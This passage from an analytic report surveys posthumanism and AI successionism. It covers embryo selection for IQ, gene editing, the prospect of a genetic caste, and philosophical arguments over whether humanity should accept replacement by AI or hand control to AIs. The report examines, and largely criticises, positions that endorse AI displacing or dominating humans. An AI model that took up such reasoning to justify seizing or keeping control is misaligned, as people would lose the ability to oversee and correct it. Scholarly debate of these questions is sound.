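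Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, challenges this with the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement changes moral status. Beyond a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but large ones might. Agar's example is a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but one who improved enough would move up. The equality of all present humans fits either kind of threshold, so it can't show that personhood is the highest moral status.

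He then argues that nobody can describe the class above persons. If the criterion for a higher status were a form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood it could do it and would already qualify. In his view, humans should therefore ask what more intelligent beings would conclude, much as a student trusts a better mathematician. Agar expects such beings to recognise a higher status because humans already recognise three levels, occupied by rocks, sentient animals and persons. He thinks the series is unlikely to stop there, since there is unlimited room for better reasoning above the human level.

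Three cases are a small basis for such a conclusion, as Agar admits, and a series of thresholds can end. In many countries, young people gain the right to leave school, then to drive and then to vote, but adults who grow wiser don't gain a second vote. Self-interest also weakens his appeal to expertise. A mathematician has nothing to gain from convincing a student that 0.999... equals 1, but the superior beings would be ruling on their own privileges. Agar stipulates that they would be sincere, but that isn't enough, since many aristocrats sincerely believed in their superiority.

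Agar thinks post-persons are possible but concludes that creating them would be wrong. He assumes that they would treat ordinary persons exactly as those persons deserved, but argues that ordinary people would still be worse off. Humans experiment on rhesus monkeys to cure human diseases, and post-persons might be similarly entitled to experiment on humans. The monkeys rarely get the resulting medicines, which suggests that humans wouldn't be compensated either. The victims would have a complaint against whoever had created the post-persons, but not against the post-persons themselves. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, the simplest way to avoid their claims is not to create them.

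Jesse Gray's *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* reaches the opposite conclusion by tying moral status to vulnerability. Beings who could control their mental states would be harder to hurt, and so might be owed less protection than ordinary people. The three philosophers disagree about what gives a being its moral status, a question that no discovery in genetics could settle.

The dispute between Buchanan and Agar has limited bearing on the fear of a ruling caste. If Buchanan is right, enhanced people who dominated others would be doing them an injustice, but that might not prevent their rule, since aristocracies have ruled for centuries without deserving to. If Agar is right, the trouble begins only with abilities far beyond the present human range, because his weak threshold treats everyone within that range as equal. How close current technology is to producing such abilities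 is an empirical question.

### What choosing an embryo can do

An IVF cycle usually leaves parents with several embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents can then implant the embryo with the highest score. For a trait such as IQ, the expected gain over an embryo picked at random is:

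gain = σ × E[best of n] × √(R²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ. E[best of n] is how far, on average, the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean, in standard deviations. R² is the share of the trait's variation in the population that the score predicts. The 2 appears because the embryos are siblings. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that the genetic variance between siblings is half that of the population, so there is less variation to select from.

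With ten embryos, E is about 1.54. If the score predicts 10 per cent of the variation, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

Researchers have to estimate R² by comparing siblings. A score can look accurate among strangers partly because people with high scores tend to come from richer or better-educated homes. Embryos from the same couple would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction is useless for choosing between them.

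Nucleus Genomics, an American company, announced a new set of scores in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company tested its intelligence score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and found that it accounted for about 19 per cent of the variance in ability. The company claims a gain of about 7 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and about 5 from the best of five. The formula gives almost exactly these gains when R² is 0.19, so any dispute about the claim must be about the score's accuracy. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated gains of about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five, which implies a score that accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variance.

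The siblings took a short and rather noisy reasoning test, so Nucleus reached the 19 per cent figure by estimating how well its genetic score would predict their ability if the test were free of error. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, the unadjusted figure would be about 11 per cent, and the gain on that test would be about 5.5 points. The adjustment is standard and suits a parent who cares more about a child's ability than about one short test, but the figures come from the company that sells the product.

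Nucleus also says that its score captures about 62 per cent of what common genetic variants contribute to cognitive ability. If that figure is measured on the same scale, a perfect score based on these variants would have an R² of about 0.31. The table shows how the expected gain in IQ points depends on accuracy and the number of embryos.

| Embryos | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.19 | R² = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
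| 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 | 15 |

Ten times as many embryos don't even double the gain, and no ordinary IVF cycle produces a hundred.

Nucleus advertises a larger number, the 14 points between the best and the worst of ten embryos. A couple without the score would pick an average embryo, not the worst, so the benefit of the score is half that. The gain is also an average over many families. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, a score this accurate would pick the embryo that grew into the cleverest of ten about one time in four, compared with one in ten by chance. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify that embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

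### The market in 2026

Parents can already buy such predictions. Nucleus screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. A competitor, Herasight, predicts height, longevity and IQ, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026). Nucleus only began scoring embryos in 2025, so no child chosen with its help is old enough to take an IQ test.

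The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening "should not be used clinically at this time". *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) looked at breast cancer risk scores in families and in embryos, and found that the differences between embryos were usually modest. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026), Ishii expects the practice to spread anyway because parents want desirable traits. He recommends that policymakers consider prohibiting it, though they might eventually allow it for serious diseases that begin late in life.

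### Editing embryos

Embryo selection can only pick the best of the genetic combinations that two parents happen to produce. Editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has and make the same change in every embryo, so it would be the more obvious route to Silver's GenRich. But editing is much further from use. The only known children born from edited embryos are those created by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first births in 2018 and went to prison for three years.

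Making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States (NPR, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). In Europe, the main treaty is the Oviedo Convention of 1997. Its Article 13, discussed in *Heritable human genome editing*, permits changes to the genome only for medical purposes and only if the aim is not to alter descendants. Britain never signed the convention but has its own ban.

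Several companies nonetheless hope to change the rules. In June 2025, about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss the future of reproduction, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, and they were interested in engineering smarter and stronger people as well as preventing disease. Undark names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics as three startups that want to edit embryos for pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

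Origin is at an early stage. NPR's reporters visited its New York laboratory, where scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test whether the company's editing tools can correct disease mutations in them. Tie called this work "the very first step". Preventive has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and press reports say it has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Its founder says it has no plans to implant embryos for now and will publish its safety results before doing so, according to *Otroci po naročilu*, an article on the Slovenian parenting site Bibaleze.si.

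Both companies say they are working on inherited diseases, some of which come from a single faulty gene. Correcting one would give a child ordinary health, which wouldn't create a ruling caste. Intelligence is much harder to edit because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, to take an illustrative figure, a gain of 15 points would require 75 edits, all of which would have to work without damaging anything else. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo selection and so has an interest in the answer, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

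A more radical method would repeat selection in the laboratory over several generations, without anyone being born. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has shown that the full cycle works in people. The estimate also assumes a score remains accurate for combinations of genes that no living person has, which nobody can check in advance.

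### How a small advantage could become a caste

A child who gained seven IQ points would still be well within the present human range, not posthuman. Siblings raised together typically differ by more than that. But a higher average matters when a group competes for a few places at the top. Suppose a tenth of all children come from selected embryos and have an average IQ of 107 instead of 100. About 6 per cent of them would exceed 130, compared with a little over 2 per cent of other children, so the selected tenth would supply nearly a quarter of all the people above 130.

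How the advantage changes over later generations depends on whom those children marry. A child inherits, on average, half of one parent's genetic advantage if the other parent has none. If selected people always married unselected ones and each couple chose the best of ten embryos, the advantage would rise from 7 points to 10.5 in the second generation, but it could never exceed 14. If they married only each other, it would grow by about 7 points each generation and reach 21 in the third. The selected tenth would then make up more than half of the people scoring above 130.

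This calculation assumes that the families start from the average, that the score keeps its accuracy, and that people with high IQs get the best positions. The first assumption is plainly false, because the earliest customers are rich. The score may also predict less well for customers whose ancestry differs from that of the group Nucleus tested it on, as is generally true of such scores.

Even after three generations, the two groups would overlap, with about one unselected person in twelve scoring above the selected group's average. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) also found that the relation between polygenic score and ability was linear, even at the extremes. People with polygenic scores three standard deviations above average had an advantage of about one to two standard deviations in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults.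 These findings support Bostrom's picture of an overlapping continuum, but that picture is only partly reassuring, since a small group could overlap with everyone else and still hold most of the top positions.

### Why a species is harder to make

Under the usual biological definition, animals that reproduce sexually belong to different species if they can't produce fertile offspring together. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne describes how new species normally form in *hybrid speciation might be rare* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016). Geography first separates two populations of one species. Selection and chance then make them more and more different, until they can no longer produce fertile hybrids if they meet again.

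In humans this would take an extremely long time. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated roughly half a million years ago, yet the two groups still had children together when they met, and most people outside Africa carry Neanderthal DNA as a result. Wells gave his Eloi and Morlocks about 800,000 years to diverge, which was more realistic than Silver's few centuries. The GenRich would also live in the same cities as the Naturals, and every child of a mixed couple would carry genes from one group to the other.

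Engineers could try to build a barrier to interbreeding deliberately. climatechange.ie's *New way to prevent genetically engineered and unaltered organisms from producing offspring* describes "synthetic incompatibility", a technique that makes altered organisms unable to breed with their wild relatives. Its inventors want to keep modified genes from escaping into nature. Building a similar barrier in people would be a separate, harder project, and parents would have a strong reason to refuse it, because it would prevent their children from having families with almost anyone they met. An added pair of chromosomes, which some writers have proposed as a way to carry new genes, might create such a barrier by accident. No product or experiment in 2026 creates one in people.

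A caste can form without any of this, as long as its members pass on their position to their children and mostly marry one another. European nobles did so for centuries with no genetic advantage in ability, and the rulers in *Gattaca* hold power mainly because employers believe in their genes. A company that persuaded employers and schools that its customers' children were superior could therefore help create a caste even if its score were almost worthless.

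Biology thus gives some support to the fear of a hereditary upper class with a modest genetic advantage, but very little to the fear of a separate species. An upper class of this kind could dominate others, but it would still be human, so humanity would not have a successor. The danger would come from unequal access and from marriage within the class, so it would call for a different remedy from the ban on altering the species that Annas and colleagues proposed. They considered equal access but dismissed it as "pie in the sky" because fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to modern medical care.

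## Moral argument: should humanity accept being replaced?

Annas and colleagues assumed that humanity ought to prevent its own replacement. Successionists disagree. Some want the universe to contain more intelligence, some want more happiness, and others regard AIs as humanity's children. An objection that refutes one of these arguments may not apply to the others.

### The New York symposium

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that humans would want it to replace them. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) mentions a gathering on the same theme in a San Francisco mansion that June. The fullest account of the New York event is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), whose reporter could attend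 on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy.

Faggella said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He saw no good reason to stop AI if it could carry the flame much further and have experiences that humans can't imagine. He thought it would be silly to try to preserve the species as it is.

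Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he wanted people to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

The Vox article shows that some people who build AI hold this view and will defend it in front of others. It can't show how many do, since a symposium on successors attracts people who already like the idea. Attendance doesn't prove agreement either, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

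Faggella's argument depends heavily on the word "worthy". If the machines that replaced humanity weren't conscious, the flame would go out, which by his own standard would be the worst possible outcome. Jan Kulveit, who led the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, complains in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then write as though they had defended the claim that the successions likely to happen without intervention would be good. Bostrom warned that the winners of a competition among machines might not even be conscious.

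### Succession as the next step in evolution

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay attacking successionism, also quotes his answer to a question about human extinction. If humans were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, Sutton said, "I think it would be OK". Someone could accept that conditional answer while denying that humans are holding anything back.

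Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded it in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", by which he means that intelligence need not run on living cells. He bases the movement on physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that futures in which it does this more effectively are more likely. In his view, life is one product of this process and AI could be a better one, and e/acc aims to speed the process up.

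Even if the physics is right, it concerns only what is probable, and Verdon needs a further reason to think that the probable outcome is good. The sun turns free energy into entropy on a far larger scale than any civilisation has, and nobody thinks it morally admirable for that. It is also inconsistent to call succession certain and campaign for it, since a certain outcome needs no help. If succession does need help, people have a choice, and they are entitled to ask what they would gain. Kulveit adds that every genocidal ideology has claimed to understand the direction of history. This is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims to understand it, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

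A more basic reply, from Vox, is that value is always value to someone. Intelligence and complexity don't benefit from being increased. If nobody in a universe full of intelligent machines enjoyed or cared about anything, it is hard to say who would be better off. This is a strong objection to valuing intelligence for its own sake, but it is much weaker against people who expect the machines to enjoy their lives, because things could then have value to the machines.

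Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is often named as an early successionist, but the evidence comes mainly from other people's accounts of his private remarks. He reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for siding with humans against digital minds, and reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step". Sutton's and Verdon's views are better documented because both have stated them publicly.

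Musk took the human side in that argument. On 5 October 2026, however, he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post similarly. Musk had used the image in 2014 to express a fear, so his attitude seems to have changed. But a bootloader stays on the disk after it runs, and Musk didn't say in the post whether humans should survive, so the post is consistent with dominance as well as replacement.

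The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis uses the same metaphor and also gives humanity a purpose. "Man evolved to mine the silicon," she writes, in an essay that Teslo (2026) discusses in *Handing over humanity*. This is mistaken as biology, because evolution has no goals. Davis could still say that people should adopt this purpose, but she would need an argument about values, which evolution can't provide.

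### Artificial children with better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues from the interests of the successors. He assumes that people will learn to build minds like their own in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and physical decline. His argument can be set out in four premises:

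1. It is wrong to gain a little for ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes which individuals will exist.
2. If so, we should also be willing to benefit future generations greatly at a comparatively small cost to ourselves.
3. Artificial beings could live much better lives than humans do, and would make more efficient use of the same resources.
4. Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort.

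He concludes that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

The last clause of the first premise deals with an old puzzle. A policy on coal affects which couples meet and when they have children, so after a century it changes who exists. The inhabitants of a hotter world can't complain that a different policy would have made them better off, because they would never have been born. Most people still think it wrong to leave them such a world. Shiller infers that duties to the future concern how well its inhabitants live, whoever they turn out to be. He then treats human and artificial children as two possible populations and argues that the artificial one would be happier. He compares this with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child who can expect the best life, which others have used to defend embryo selection.

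Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humanity, and would not bar anyone from having children. Each generation might be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse replacement. In a footnote, he says it would be about as plausible to replace all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals.

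Shiller considers the objection that imperfection gives life depth because people value overcoming obstacles. He answers that designers could give artificial beings obstacles too. That seems right, but every human limitation they added would make the artificial lives more like human ones, and the third premise requires a large difference between them.

The harm to present people is a more serious difficulty. Many want grandchildren, and many work on things they expect others to continue, so the end of the species might harm them greatly even if they were comfortable. The ban on force also makes the conclusion almost impossible to carry out, so Shiller's thesis is closer to advice about what to hope for than to a plan. If only 1 per cent of the present population kept having enough children to replace themselves, every later generation would still include about 80 million humans.

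The argument also works only if resources are scarce. If the solar system has room for both populations, someone who wants future beings to live well could add the artificial ones without removing the humans.

### Super-beneficiaries

Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this view by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more wellbeing out of every resource than people do that utilitarians would have to give it everything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that such beings might be built. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving wellbeing from resources.

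They describe several ways digital minds could reach that position. Digital minds might take little energy to run. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. On faster hardware, a mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, although the extra hardware would cost money.

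Digital minds might also feel more pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could make a digital mind's pleasures as intense as the worst pains. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, they could also build minds with desires that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist.

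Few readers will think that a galaxy full of minds content to count stars would be a great improvement on human life. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some theories of wellbeing exclude such preferences, but think that digital minds could do well by most theories, including those that value knowledge, friendship and achievement. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom treat having a large population as one way for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries, although a larger population doesn't make any one mind better at turning resources into wellbeing. This matters morally because starving a thousand people to delight one utility monster seems outrageous, but giving a thousand ordinary digital people more in total than one human gets could simply be fair.

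This argument does not commit Shulman and Bostrom to accepting replacement. They warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting those interests naively could be "disastrous for humanity". People could avoid the conflict by not creating super-beneficiaries, as Agar recommended for post-persons. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, the case for creating them is strong if adding happy beings to the world is good in itself. If it isn't, the case depends partly on whether anyone who already exists would benefit.

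For a world with super-beneficiaries, the paper discusses giving them 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. AI Frontiers describes the human share as a terrarium. The size of that share depends on what is divided. One ten-thousandth of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Northern Ireland. The same fraction of the sun's output is roughly 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the resources of space were available, humans could be far richer than they are now, and a utilitarian would give up only a ten-thousandth of what the successors might have had.

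People who think in terms of duties rather than totals might also accept a division that leaves humans one ten-thousandth of the resources. *Super-beneficiaries* notes that, on such views, how anyone uses other galaxies may not matter much. But somebody would have to enforce the division. AI Frontiers argues that utilitarians don't control how AI develops and, if they had to choose between humans and AIs, would almost certainly choose the AIs. Humans could not defend their share with so few resources, so they would live under AI dominance, even if comfortably.

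### AIs as descendants

Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children", and Sutton similarly compares them to children, whom people guide and then let grow into their own beings. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) claims that AIs are literally humanity's descendants. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things that it causes to exist and that share its tendency to produce more. Culture can pass on a likeness just as DNA can, and AIs are inheriting as much human culture as they can absorb.

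Hanson observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people who fear AI wrongly treat it as a rival rather than a descendant. He accepts that his definition of a descendant includes an author's novel and even a pebble that someone kicks into other pebbles, though the pebbles soon stop rolling and that lineage ends. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit many features, need support, can spread in many circumstances, and do little harm to other descendants.

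The condition about harm counts against succession. A person's biological grandchildren are descendants too, and AIs that displaced them would do them the greatest possible harm. Once built, future AIs would also share the planet with living people, which would make the AIs rivals as well as descendants.

Several of Hanson's readers objected that he had stretched the word "descendant" to cover AIs without explaining why anyone should care. People love their children because of instinct, upbringing and years of shared life, and a wider definition doesn't extend that love to machines. One reader wrote that AIs think so differently that they "might as well be alien invaders". Hanson could reply that parents have learned to love very unusual children, but that would be a prediction about how people will feel, and it would hold only for AIs they had come to know.

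John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* makes a more modest use of the comparison with children. It argues that creating artificial beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because it would help to ensure that lives something like ours continue after we die. This argument gives people no reason to stop having human children.

### Partiality and "Eigenism"

Most people think a parent does nothing wrong by rescuing her own child from a fire instead of two strangers. Defenders of species partiality, giving human interests extra weight because they are human, rely on the same intuition. If a special tie can justify extra concern within a family, it might also justify humans keeping the future for their own kind. AI Frontiers contrasts this intuition with the view of Paul Farmer, a physician whom the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer admires. Farmer called it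 a "failure of empathy" that he loved his daughter more than other children.

Critics reply that racists also favour their own kind. The comparison has some force and limits what partiality can justify. A parent may save her own child first, but may not take a stranger's kidney to do it. Similarly, partiality could justify declining to create a successor, or keeping the land people live on, without justifying the torture of a conscious machine.

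The AI Frontiers essay blames utilitarians for most of the danger. It argues that accelerationists sound more callous, but that utilitarians are more persuasive and hold more senior positions at AI companies. It proposes that the American government treat their influence as an "insider threat". The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it discusses would endorse human extinction. Part of its evidence about them is who married or shared a house with whom, which shows that they know each other but not what they would do if human survival conflicted with maximizing total wellbeing.

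The essay's alternative is Eigenism, a theory by Dan Hendrycks. Someone deciding between outcomes should prefer the one with the highest value of:

V = Σ cᵢwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the wellbeing of a being and cᵢ is how closely that being is connected to the person deciding. Utilitarians in effect set every c to 1, so for a parent, two strangers outweigh their own child. If the parent's connection to the child is 0.5 and to each stranger 0.01, saving the child scores 0.5 and saving both strangers scores 0.02. A vast number of happy but unconnected AIs would add little to the total, so under Eigenism people wouldn't have to make way for them.

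Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, explains in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* that Hendrycks measures connection by similarity of information. He objects that a parent would then have to save a stranger's child rather than her own if the stranger's child happened to resemble her more. Hendrycks also divides concern among copies, so making a million extra copies of a man under torture would hardly make things worse.

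In Hendrycks's own estimates, which he calls illustrative, people matter to themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does. If everyone else on Earth were a foreign stranger, one person's interest would outweigh the same interest of all of them combined more than forty times over. This is far from the common sense that Eigenism is meant to capture. The theory also gives biological humans no special protection. A digital mind that closely copied someone's memories and character could matter more to that person than most of humanity.

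Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, discussed the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum thread that attributes it to Hendrycks. If that is right, the essay recommends its author's own theory. One participant pointed out that effective altruists are "almost obsessively" worried about human extinction. Utilitarians can favour human survival because they doubt that AIs will have wellbeing, or fear that it will be negative. The same participant complained that the essay rejects impartiality merely because its conclusion is unwelcome, though slave owners would also have found impartial ethics unwelcome.

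The point about slavery is a fair reply to anyone who treats discomfort as a refutation. But slave owners were wronging people who existed, whereas an AI that nobody has built does not suffer from not being built. Impartiality is much harder to reject once conscious AIs exist, and the question then is how to share the world with them.

Non-utilitarian philosophers have this problem too. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) reviewed three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI. They found that all three endorse general principles that invite people to rank human interests far below those of animals or AIs, but recommend fairly conservative policies. A government that barred utilitarians from AI companies would therefore not keep this reasoning out.

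### Consent, and handing over control

Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who set out to replace humanity would have to use force or trickery. This objection applies however good the successor is, because replacing people this way would still override their wishes. Shiller's version avoids the objection because he rules out force, but it needs almost everybody to agree.

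It is harder to say what valid consent would look like. A majority vote seems too little for a decision that would end every dissenter's family line, and unanimity among eight billion people is impossible. Future generations can't vote. Nobody agreed to the industrial revolution either, but people who disliked its effects could later change them, whereas replacement would leave no humans to reconsider it.

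A growing number of writers on AI want humans to survive but give up control. Teslo calls this "handoverism" and reports that people in San Francisco commonly describe it as one of the better outcomes. In this report's terms, it is dominance that humans have chosen. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, and much quicker and better at difficult decisions. He would hand over control only to AIs that had passed tests of their motives and philosophical ability and had made good decisions when less was at stake. He proposes a bargain in which humans keep the resources near home and the AIs use distant space to produce as much value as possible.

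Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that a world under permanent human control might disenfranchise far more digital minds. He also compares handing over power to AIs with representative democracy, in which people already give power to others. The analogy fails on the point that matters most to Teslo, who asks what democracy would mean in such a world. Voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election. Bentham's Bulldog does require AIs that are willing to change their values, but that wouldn't give the public the power to remove them.

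### Does becoming posthuman also end in replacement?

Transhumanists usually want people themselves to become posthuman, rather than a separate race of machines to inherit the Earth. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) describes becoming posthuman as the movement's ultimate goal. The investor Peter Thiel illustrated the difference in a 2025 interview. When asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated for so long that the interviewer remarked on it, then said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but he did not want to become a computer program, saying, "I'd rather have my body."

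Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the distinction obscures more than it clarifies. Torres describes two steps: people create posthumans or become posthuman themselves, and the posthumans then replace everyone else. People who want only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers this view totally implausible because unaltered humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up land and energy that the posthumans could put to other purposes. Torres asks why anyone would expect humans to last for more than a brief moment.

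The argument works only if posthumans would remove whatever is useless to them, and it is not obvious that they would. People keep pets, protect gorillas and look after relatives who will never work again. But they have also driven many species to extinction, usually because they wanted the land. Posthumans who had once been ordinary people would presumably have ordinary relatives, at least at first. And if they could use the resources of space, they would lose very little by leaving the Earth alone.

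Coexistence is therefore possible, but it would have to last for a very long time. If the protection of humans had a 1 per cent chance of failing completely each century, humans would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, and less than one chance in 10,000 of lasting 100,000. The odds would be much better if the arrangement became safer with age, as some constitutions do. Torres is probably wrong that humans would vanish almost at once in every such world, but a defender of coexistence has to explain what would keep the risk low after the founders had gone.

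Universal uploading would end the biological species even if everyone felt they had survived. In the 2025 article, Torres argues that they would not have survived, because an upload would not be the person who was copied. If each copy were that person, then when one of two copies died, the person would be both alive and dead. A transhumanist could answer that survival doesn't require strict identity, only enough continuity of memory and character.

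Torres's evidence about particular people is weaker than the general argument. Torres lists Sam Altman, who has said that humans will have to merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out, but infers that outcome from the goal of transcending those limitations. Torres also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways". The suggestion that he was asking whether to keep humans around is Torres's interpretation.

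These readings draw on the label TESCREAL, which Torres coined with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating many kinds of posthuman mind, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists study how to reason better, and longtermists hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

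Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, thinks the label describes a real similarity. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would notice similar common ground between American Republicans and Democrats. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the label's seven beliefs as accepting them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

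Torres now defends the word "TESCREAL" as simply a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. This is reasonable as intellectual history, since the seven groups it covers share ideas and often members. But it makes the label a poor guide to what individuals believe. To learn whether a particular effective altruist would accept the end of *Homo sapiens*, one has to look at what that person has said.

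### Religious and revised humanism

In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV writes that when new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity, "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Vox takes this as a case for using technology to heal people but not to augment the species. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image, not because they are clever or happy, so a more capable machine would give nobody a reason to step aside. Buchanan reached a similar conclusion without appealing to religion, arguing that all persons have the same moral status however well they reason.

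Under this theological answer, humans never have to prove themselves better than machines, but people who don't share the theology need another reason to hold the same belief. The answer also gives little guidance on which changes would make someone less human. Vox objects that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed the shape of people's jaws and algorithms are now changing how they pay attention.

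The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the view that human nature is fixed "the naive version of humanism". In her own work, she treats people as continually remaking themselves through their choices. On such a view, a humanist could welcome some enhancements and refuse others, and would mainly want humans to keep making those choices. That would rule out being replaced or handing over control, but not becoming posthuman gradually. It leaves open how a society should decide when its members want to become very different things.

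### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit's explanation of successionism's appeal doesn't depend on whether its claims are true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Many feel sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, or don't want to end up on the losing side of history. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology tends to improve life. Successionism should spread easily among them because it relieves all this discomfort at once, by letting them believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

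Kulveit describes successionism as drawing on ideas that were already available, such as contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the campaign against speciesism, the idea of AIs as children, and a celebration of strength that he traces to the Italian Futurists. He believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he puts his counter-arguments in an appendix because he thinks people adopt the view for reasons other than the arguments for it.

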